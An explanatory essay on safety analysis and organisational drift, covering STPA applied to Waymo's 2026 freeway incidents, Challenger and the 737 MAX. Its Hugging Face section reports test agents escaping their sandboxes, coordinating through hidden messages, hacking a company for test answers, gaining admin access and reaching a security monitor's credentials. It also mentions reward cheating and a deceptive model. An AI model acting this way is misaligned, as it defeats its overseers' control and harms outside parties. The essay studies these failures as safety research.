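On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

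The problem had begun in the spring, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo supplied the information in the report, so it gives the company's version of events. The later entries in the table come from the Associated Press and from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

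| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Passed signs closing the ramps and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
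| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents. Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November | |
| 6 November | One car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic | Video of the incident spread widely |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | California imposed its ban two days later, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every other market |

According to Waymo, the autumn closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they were hazards that did not become losses. Such incidents can still be frightening. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who posted in May that the car had sped through cones and past construction trucks with the police behind it. This is only one shaken passenger's account, but it fits the date and place of the May incidents.

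Waymo also has a strong safety record. The company found that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo was assessing itself, but the difference is large.

This finding doesn't conflict with the DMV's. The 82% figure is based on crashes, and the closed-lane incidents caused none, so it would be the same however many of them occurred. Even with a low average, these cars could be more dangerous to road workers than human drivers are, while being much safer for everyone else. But a ban has its own risks if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often.

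### Four steps of a hazard analysis

Leveson and John Thomas turned STAMP into a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out what might lead to them. The analysis below illustrates each step with the closed freeways. It is only an illustration based on public accounts, and it leaves out a great deal that Waymo's engineers would know.

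The analyst starts with the losses that people want to avoid, which here are the death or injury of a road worker, a passenger or anyone else on the road. The hazard is a driverless car moving through a lane closed to traffic. The analyst then turns the hazard into a safety constraint, which is that a driverless car must not drive in a closed lane.

The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. If the system is Waymo, the road crews' cones are part of the surroundings and the cars have to cope with them. If it is the whole freeway, the analyst might also ask the crews to publish every closure in a form that cars can read, a cheap remedy that an analyst using the narrower boundary could miss.

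The analyst then draws the control structure, simplified here as a table.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car | Steering, braking, choosing a route | Sensors and maps |
| Remote assistance staff | The driving software | Help in unusual situations | Information from the car |
| Waymo's safety committee | The fleet | Suspending freeway driving, requiring changes | Reports of incidents |
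| Road crews and police | Traffic | Cones, signs, hand signals, rolling roadblocks | What they can see |
| California's DMV | Waymo | Permits and restrictions | Company reports, public complaints |

Laying out the structure this way makes weak connections easier to notice. A road worker can shout at a human driver who strays past the cones, but may have no way to signal a driverless car except by standing in front of it. California has provided a connection for emergencies. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can put an area off limits to driverless cars during a public safety incident, and any already inside must leave. Roadworks happen every night, so they would need a more routine way to communicate with the cars.

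### Unsafe commands

In the third step, the analyst asks whether each control action could cause a hazard in any of four ways. The controller might not give the command when it is needed, or might give it when it does harm. It might also give the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table shows these questions applied to one command by the driving software and one by Waymo's committee.

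| How the command could be unsafe | The software changes lane | The committee suspends freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car stays in a lane that is closed ahead | Cars keep using freeways after repeated incidents |
| Given when it does harm | The car steers between cones to avoid something else | Cars in the middle of a trip stop on the freeway |
| Wrong time or order | The car moves over only after passing the first cones | The suspension starts after more cars have entered closed lanes |
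| Wrong duration | The car stops moving over while still partly in the closed lane | The suspension ends before the fault is fixed, or continues so long that passengers switch to more dangerous drivers |

Some of these are invented, but others resemble what happened. In May, cars steered between cones. Waymo returned to freeways in June, and by autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again, so the suspension may have ended too soon.

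When a fault is rare, a company can't easily tell how long a suspension should last. If a car entered a closed lane once in 100,000 freeway trips, there would be a 37% chance of completing 100,000 trips without seeing the fault. The company would need about 300,000 trips without the fault to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Testing the cars only on routes with closures would take far fewer trips, provided the closures were as varied as the real ones.

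The question about duration also applies to another of Waymo's recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision after a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers reports that the cars were failing to stay stopped for hand signals. An analyst who asked "What if the car stops obeying too soon?" might have anticipated this case. Waymo finished updating the software for it on 6 November.

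### Why a controller would give an unsafe command

The final step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. Waymo told NHTSA that in the spring incidents the software had either failed to recognise construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In STPA's terms, the first cause is a wrong process model, and the second, where the software recognises the zone but drives in anyway, is a bad control algorithm. Better cameras might solve the first problem but not the second.

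Waymo's June update addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down whenever they might be in one. As the stopping distances above show, a car that recognises cones late can still stop if it is going slowly enough. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and allowed remote staff to do more if a car entered one.

The incidents continued, so an analyst should look further up the control structure. The committee presumably let the cars back on to freeways because it believed the update had worked. If so, its process model was wrong, and the analyst should ask what feedback could have corrected it. The recall report lists Waymo's changes but gives no test results. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating a similar case, in which an earlier update may have failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped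 school buses, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

The analyst finishes by turning the scenarios into requirements. A requirement that a car never cross a line of cones to avoid another hazard might be too strict, because an empty closed lane could be the safest place to go if a lorry is skidding towards the car. A better requirement would specify which dangers justify entering a closed lane and how the car should behave there. The constraint from the first step therefore needs exceptions, and somebody has to rank the dangers.

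This exercise does not show that STPA would have predicted the incidents, because anyone who has read the recall report can write a scenario that matches it. Both causes Waymo gave were also faults in the driving software, which good testing of the software alone might have found.

The system view is more useful for explaining what protects the road workers now. Rivers reports that Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes and is still working on a remedy. In the meantime it keeps them off freeways. The software presumably still has the fault, but a car that never uses a freeway cannot drive into a closed freeway lane. The arrangement is safe even though one part is unreliable, but it also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Those tests depend on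 the kind of supervision that failed in Tempe.

### Does the method work on AI?

STPA developed through work on aircraft and power plants. To find out whether it suits AI, Rismani and colleagues tried it on three different systems. The first was a simple statistical model (a linear regression) for warning Dutch doctors that a premature baby might be developing sepsis. The second, under development in Canada, learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes, and no person approves each dose. The third was the use of image generators by video storyboard artists.

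The researchers knew some of these systems better than others. For the sepsis model, they relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with its developers. For the insulin system, they met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

Rismani and colleagues concluded that the four steps can be applied to AI but need adapting, because some models are opaque, act with little supervision or produce complicated outputs. These difficulties vary greatly between a linear regression and an image generator. The researchers set out their adaptations in a guideline called PHASE, which they report helps analysts notice hazards that build up from several small problems, consider social causes of harm, trace each harm to someone who could reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards. These findings are the researchers'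 reflections on their own use of the method. They did not have a second group analyse the same systems with a different method.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined AI companies' safety frameworks and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no structured method for identifying hazards. He therefore applied STPA to a scenario from an earlier paper, in which an AI agent that may not be trustworthy helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code.

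Mylius started from a ready-made list of 18 hazards and concentrated on one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. The analysis identified at least 24 control actions. Asking the four questions about each gives at least 96 possibilities, so Mylius followed up only a handful. These included developers being slow to shut the agent down after it tries to leak something, and a human reviewer approving harmful work. The paper concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. That seems likely, since a long list of prompts should turn up more than an open discussion, but the paper's evidence is one worked example. Stronger evidence would come from having separate teams analyse the same scenario with and without STPA, and comparing how many important causes each found and how long they took.

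A study of public services came closer to such a comparison. Many governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to map a tool that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The group included city staff, ombudsmen and members of civil society groups. The researchers then used the maps in an STPA.

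The participants' knowledge revealed hazards that the register alone did not: the tool's performance could deteriorate, and people could be refused benefits or be unable to contest a wrong decision. The study therefore compared a public document with the same document plus eight informed people. It shows that the register was incomplete, but not that STPA was better than asking the participants what worried them. The tool also applies written legal rules rather than a trained model, and the eight participants included neither its developers nor benefit applicants.

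### When the AI is what needs controlling

An analyst can place an AI model in a control structure as a controller or as something that must itself be controlled. Waymo's driving software is a controller because it gives commands to the car. In Mylius's scenario, the agent must also be controlled, and the analysis allows that it may be working against the company. STPA does not assume that a model is harmless in itself, so people who regard the model's behaviour as the main hazard can use the method too.

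*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STAMP and STPA to analyse how people could lose control of AI systems. AI researchers often use "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In STAMP the phrase covers any breach of a safety constraint, so a Waymo car in a closed lane is a small loss of control. Barrett and colleagues use this broader sense to connect everyday faults with extreme ones.

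They went through the parts of a control loop, including the process model, the sensors and the delays between them, and listed ways AI could make each one fail. They then tried the list on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. A list like this could help someone who runs such a system and does not know where to begin.

However, the study covers only one simple arrangement, with the system already in operation. It leaves out groups of agents, self-improving systems and systems with no single controller, which are among the cases that worry AI researchers most. It also does not address alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. The researchers say it is an open question whether the framework would apply to AI more capable than people.

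### Whether it prevents accidents

None of these four studies was designed to show that STPA reduces accidents. Two of the three systems Rismani and colleagues chose were still being developed, and Mylius worked from a hypothetical scenario. Finding more hazards is useful only if someone then fixes them, and a long list could distract a team from the few that matter.

The nearest thing to evidence about accidents comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects and judged that an analysis done at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But they were judging their own analysis, and they already knew about the incidents. The trial also aimed to keep a service running rather than to prevent injuries.

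A direct test would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose developers used STPA on half of a large group of similar AI systems and their usual methods on the other half. If the STPA half had 5 accidents and the other half 10, chance could easily explain the difference. Researchers could instead count hazards, such as entries into closed lanes, which happen more often than collisions, but they would have to assume that fewer hazards mean fewer injuries. That assumption is reasonable for a car among road workers, though less obviously so for a welfare decision.

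### Constraints for a model that can do anything

Rismani and colleagues point out that STPA developed around losses such as plane crashes, which people rarely disagree about, whereas they often dispute which effects of AI count as harm, and the answer can change with the context. Somebody has to choose the losses before the analysis can start, and De Troya and colleagues regard this choice as partly political. For example, a city's finance office might list wrongly paid benefits as a loss, while an ombudsman would be more concerned about wrongly refused ones.

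Constraints for a general-purpose model are difficult to write, even where everyone agrees on the loss. For the doctors' practice that summarises hospital letters, a good constraint would be that no summary leaves out a change of dose. An analyst can write this because the job is known. But the company that trained the model also sells it to novelists, lawyers and schools, and a novelist may want a summary that leaves out almost everything.

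Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the words alone whether an output is safe. A parent might ask a model which cleaning products are dangerous to mix in order to keep them apart, and someone else might ask the same thing in order to hurt a neighbour. The two exchanges could be identical in wording and differ only in what happens next, so no constraint on the text could allow one and forbid the other.

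A language model also has too many possible outputs to analyse one by one. A car can do only a few things, such as steer, brake and accelerate, and an analyst can ask four questions about each. A language model that chooses among 50,000 word fragments can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different strings of 100 fragments. An analyst has to group these by effect, such as "leaves out a change of dose", and each new use of the model brings new effects.

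One response is to have whoever deploys the model write the constraints for each use. This suits the doctors' practice, but a small practice may not have anyone who can do the analysis, and the developer will know more about how the model tends to fail. Another is for developers to concentrate on a few extreme losses that almost everyone wants to prevent. Those are easier to agree on, but this approach does not address the dose.

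A developer can also limit what a system can do instead of trying to judge everything it produces. Someone who wants to stop an agent leaking code can cut its connection to the internet, just as Waymo can keep its cars off freeways. Checking whether a connection exists is much easier than checking whether a piece of text contains a secret. Such limits make the agent less useful, so Mylius includes an agent that is no longer helpful among the losses.

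Limits of this kind are less dependable for a capable agent than for a car. A Waymo car told to stay off the freeway has no reason to look for another way on, but an agent blocked from the internet might look for another way to reach it in order to finish a task. The strength of the limit would then depend partly on how persistent and skilful the model was. STPA can prompt an analyst to consider this possibility, but it does not estimate how likely a particular model is to try.

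## How organisations drift towards accidents

Safety limits have to hold through years of ordinary work, while people are under pressure to go faster and spend less. Researchers use the term "drift" for the gradual movement of ordinary practice towards the limit of safe operation. Drift can happen even when everyone makes sensible decisions based on what they can see from their own job.

### Pressure towards an unseen boundary

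Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described work as taking place in a space with three boundaries (*Risk management in a dynamic society*, 1997). A company that crosses the first goes out of business, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they will accept, and one that crosses the third may have an accident.

People have a lot of freedom inside this space, because no instruction covers every detail of a job. They keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Managers press for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do things, so over time these variations tend to move the work towards the third boundary. People notice cost and effort every day but rarely notice that an accident has become more likely.

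Backup precautions make this boundary harder to see, because nothing happens when someone skips one of them. Suppose a ferry company makes 100 sailings a year and has three precautions against leaving port in a dangerous state. Each fails once in 100 sailings, for unrelated reasons, so all three should fail together about once in 10,000 years. Two managers in different departments then each drop a different precaution to save time. Each believes the other two precautions are still in place and expects an accident once a century. But only one precaution is left, so the company can expect about one accident a year.

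After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule. Rasmussen thought this explained little, because people constantly break rules to get their work done. Civil servants who want to cause disruption without walking out can do so by following every rule to the letter.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 a British car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut unless someone reported otherwise.

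Rasmussen traced the Zeebrugge ferry disaster to decisions in separate parts of the business. The ferry was less stable because the shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and there were too many passengers on board. Managers had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to dock in a new way. The crew filled tanks with water to lower the bow to the ramp, and the ship sailed before they had emptied them. The schedule was tight, and the crew had developed unsafe shortcuts.

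The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and companies, and none of them could see all the decisions together. Rasmussen concluded that in such conditions an accident does not depend on one particular mistake. If the crew had closed the doors that day, some other ordinary slip would very likely have caused an accident later. Nobody can test this claim about a single ship, and a warning light on the bridge would probably have prevented this disaster, even with the tight schedule.

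Rasmussen preferred remedies that make the boundary of safe operation visible, as a warning light does. He doubted that wider safety margins would last, since people tend to use them up, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns can move people back from the boundary, but only while they continue.

### *Challenger* and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might not work in the cold, but managers overruled them.

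The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this decision in a 1996 book. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) summarise her account in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had openly recorded damage to the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable and the next launch became easier to approve. The schedule had slipped repeatedly, and engineers gradually went from having to show that a flight was safe to having to show that it was unsafe if they wanted to stop it, as did anyone else who objected to a launch.

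Vaughan thought the managers were competent and believed the Challenger launch was safe because their organisation had given them reasons to believe it. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

A safe flight is weak evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far when they call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Shuttles had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch. If the risk of disaster had been one in 25 on every flight, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. If the risk had been one in 100, the chance would have been 79%. The record therefore favoured the lower risk by only about two to one. All 24 launches were also in warmer weather, and a count of safe returns leaves out the damaged seals.

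In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe a related but slower cycle. Close oversight reduces accidents until it seems expensive and unnecessary. Managers then cut it, and because accidents do not increase immediately, the cut looks harmless. NASA built a strong safety programme after a launch-pad fire in 1967, but reduced it once officials considered shuttle flights routine. It reorganised its safety offices after *Challenger*, but when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found many of the old weaknesses again.

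### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing added the MCAS program to the 737 MAX for commercial reasons. Airbus had announced an updated plane, and Boeing could respond faster and more cheaply by modifying the 737 than by designing a new aircraft. Airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training if regulators approved the plane as a version of the existing 737. But the modified plane's larger engines changed how it handled, and MCAS was meant to compensate. At first MCAS was a minor program that would act only in rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power over the plane and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Small changes can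 each pass such an assessment and still add up to a dangerous one if assessors compare each new version only with the last.

Knowledge of the risk was also divided. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing pointed regulators to the program's good record on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis on its behalf. According to a congressional investigation, FAA managers overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns.

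The 737 MAX is not a clear case of innocent drift. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to "suppress many safety activities", which sounds more deliberate than anything in Vaughan's account of *Challenger*. The difference affects the remedy, because better information helps when people cannot see a risk, but if they see it and carry on, someone needs the power to stop them.

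### Six lessons for AI developers

Kroll and colleagues argue that somebody usually knew about the danger before a disaster and the organisation failed to act, so most disasters are not freak events. They draw six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not yet learned.

| Lesson | Earlier example | Warning sign in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Knowledge about the shuttle's seals was scattered across teams | Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
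| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing's 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers cannot veto them |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | The US submarine *Scorpion* sank after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul | Companies see themselves as being in a race |
| Bad news does not travel | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a test revealed a weakness | Legal and publicity staff handle findings about harm |
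| Safe components do not guarantee a safe system | Operators at Chernobyl said they had followed procedure | Developers rely on filters and other added safeguards |
| Organisations push responsibility on to operators | Uber's test driver in Tempe | Companies expect users to catch the AI's mistakes |

The bank shows how an organisation can weaken its own warning system. When its risk staff found that a rise in interest rates would badly damage its bond holdings, they changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

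Developers can also miss a risk they are looking for. The developers of one American healthcare model were worried about racial bias, but the model used the cost of patients' past treatment to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

The table's last column is less well supported than the middle one. Kroll and colleagues give real examples from technology companies, but they do not measure how common these problems are among AI developers or whether other industries have fewer of them.

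### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. But the agents could use a service for installing software, and they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through it. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

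The table follows OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the alert on 27 June, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for one another, then reached the internet | One team noticed both in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator access to the installation service | Received a security alert but let the test continue |
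| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Restored their message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network | Began stopping the tests, traced the connection and told Hugging Face |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They fixed the security flaws they knew of, and the agents found new ones on the day the service came back. Marais and Leveson describe the general pattern, in which a quick repair removes the symptom and much of the pressure to find the cause.

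OpenAI also gave its internal tests weaker protection than its public products. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

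These events clearly show that important information did not reach the people who needed it. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI had come to accept danger as normal. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June misjudged a warning, but neither account shows that they had grown used to such warnings.

The agents' own behaviour also contributed in a way that has no parallel at NASA. Unlike the shuttle's seals, which eroded passively, the agents searched for a way past the safeguards and told other agents about it. During one training run, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and some earned higher rewards by cheating.

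### Whether the comparison holds

Barkett and colleagues cite this incident as a sign that AI developers are drifting. They describe four mechanisms behind the normalization of deviance and find each of them in AI:

- **Pressure to produce.** AI companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China.
- **False assurance from past success.** Developers take good test results and a release without disaster as signs that the next model will also be safe.
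- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers and product teams work separately, so warnings may not reach the people who decide on a release. Several safety researchers have publicly resigned, saying that their companies put products first.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing checked its own plane for the FAA.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar mechanisms in all five industries it covered, from nuclear power to healthcare. But their own three cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, all ended in disaster. The cases include no organisations that faced the same pressures and never had a serious accident, so they cannot show how often drift leads to one.

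Deviance is also harder to identify when the standards are new. NASA's engineers could inspect a seal and measure the damage, whereas AI companies are still working out what to measure. A company that loosens a rule may be drifting, or it may have found that the rule did nothing useful. Barkett and colleagues also argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift. That is true, but it means a company's compliance with the rules cannot count as evidence against their theory.

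They accept that their evidence would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions, and that AI companies know more about such dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

### Signs of pressure and restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This gave them a strong reason to keep releasing products. There were signs in 2025 that the burden of proof was already shifting. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said publicly that year that a company statement favoured releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

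OpenAI nevertheless slowed down after the Hugging Face incident. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that it paused much of its model development for two weeks. It also expanded its testing of Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the incident, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the incident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said the company had strengthened its protections. OpenAI may have chosen the release date because of commercial pressure or simply because it had finished the extra work.

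The next decision is better evidence of restraint, because shelving a model costs a company money. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters (September 2026) reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and Moon (2026) described the problem as deception in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI required the model to be shown safe before release, a standard NASA had failed to apply to the launch of *Challenger*.

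In August Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is a better sign than OpenAI's pause, which followed a public embarrassment.

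These decisions show that restraint is possible under competition, but not that it will last. NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years after *Challenger* and still lost *Columbia*. On Rasmussen's account, the pressure to save money and effort never stops, so restraint will be tested most when public attention has moved on and a rival is ahead.

### Telling drift from learning

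Barkett and colleagues suggest studying how AI companies revise their safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the changes should follow events such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive.

This would be a useful test, but a short record could be misleading. In August 2026 OpenAI was dealing with a serious incident, a new model and a planned share sale, so a policy change that month could fit either explanation. Researchers would need many revisions from several companies, and the people judging whether each revision made the rules stricter should not know what the company's rivals had just done.

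Incident records would provide more direct evidence. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. The number of reports would be a poor measure by itself. Marais and Leveson note that reports of near-collisions tripled when the FAA promised pilots immunity from prosecution, then fell to about a sixth when it withdrew the promise, presumably because pilots reported fewer of them and not because flying had become that much safer.

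The time between a warning and a response may be more informative. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks after the sighting in late May to begin stopping the tests. Its new rules expect staff to pause activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Outsiders could check whether staff follow this rule if OpenAI published its response times. Prompt pauses a year from now, including in the week before a major release, would suggest that the company had learned, while longer delays, more exceptions or a narrower definition of "severe" would suggest drift.

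### High-reliability practices for AI

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, proposed applying five practices of high-reliability organisations to AI. These organisations study every failure and near miss, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for any surprising event. They always have a small group who know in detail what the system is doing. They practise improvising. They let anyone raise an alarm and stop work, and they spread news of anomalies throughout the organisation so that it reaches whoever understands them. Spreading news this way might have brought the sighting in May to the attention of the people handling the outage in July.

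Dietterich wanted AI systems to support these habits, for example by checking their own behaviour for anomalies and reporting problems to the right person. He also thought nobody should use AI in high-risk situations where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people wanted for arrest, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, 91% of all alarms. Staff with time to check each alarm might use the technology safely, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not, so Dietterich opposed putting it in American police body cameras.

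He also suggested that AI should watch the staff for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations. Axios reported that in the Hugging Face incident, agents gained access to credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. This makes his suggestion look riskier, because a monitor gives little protection if the agents it watches can tamper with it.

An important precondition for high reliability is a stable technology that staff know thoroughly. AI developers do not meet it, because they replace their models often and cannot fully explain how the models behave. Regulators move more slowly than developers. Rasmussen reported that American agencies typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, so some had turned to imposing general duties instead.

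Some of the practices do not depend on stable technology. A company whose models change every few months can still investigate near misses and let any employee stop a test. But Kroll and colleagues warn that permission to object achieves little unless managers have agreed in advance to act on the objection. They point to the engineers who keep large websites running, who agree with managers on how much downtime is tolerable and can hold back new features if a service exceeds the limit. Managers can usually overrule them, but must then review what happened. The arrangement works partly because outages are common enough to count. AI companies could set similar limits on warning signs such as escapes from a sandbox, which are more common than disasters.

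Dietterich's condition about where to use AI would also need to cover non-public uses such as testing. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and it did the damage during a safety evaluation.

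## How AI systems become tightly coupled

The doctors' practice described earlier has some slack, because a doctor sees the model's summary before anyone changes a prescription. Suppose the practice connects the model to its prescribing software, so the model can change a dose and send the order to the pharmacy by itself. The model makes the same mistakes as before, but a mistake can now reach the pharmacy before a doctor sees it.

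AI systems also become more tightly coupled when they act too fast for people to step in, when agents hand work directly to one another, and when many organisations depend on the same model or supplier.

### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Perrow suggested in *Accidents, Normal* that global financial markets and software failures might belong among the risky systems. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. AI systems are opaque, and many make and carry out decisions faster than a person can stop them. Maas adds that people may not recognise a near miss in an opaque system, so they lose the warnings that operators of other technologies learn from.

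Maas made an exception for decisions that pass through slow institutions. An algorithm that advises judges on sentencing may be biased, which is a serious problem, but courts act slowly enough for someone to spot the errors. Maas was most worried about competitive settings such as trading, hacking and war, where slowing down means losing.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged the AI of the time to be complex but loosely coupled, like the universities on Perrow's chart. Few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change as developers combined models, and gave the example of a self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model.

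The two papers disagree partly because they cover different things. Maas considered whole AI systems, including the markets and battlefields around them, whereas Bianchi and colleagues mostly considered links between models. Bianchi and colleagues also defined coupling as how much components depend on one another, without Perrow's emphasis on time. By Perrow's definition, two models that pass a document between them are loosely coupled if someone has a day to check it, while a single model steering a car is tightly coupled to the road.

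Bianchi and colleagues added two properties to the ones Perrow identified. AI is widely available, so many more groups can have an accident with it than with a reactor. It is also incomplete, in that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy. They credit Chan, who applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2021, with the point that a model may do badly on data unlike its test data.

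They also wrote that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow did not count it as a system accident. Their argument about AI does not depend on Chernobyl, but the example makes the theory look better at predicting accidents than it is.

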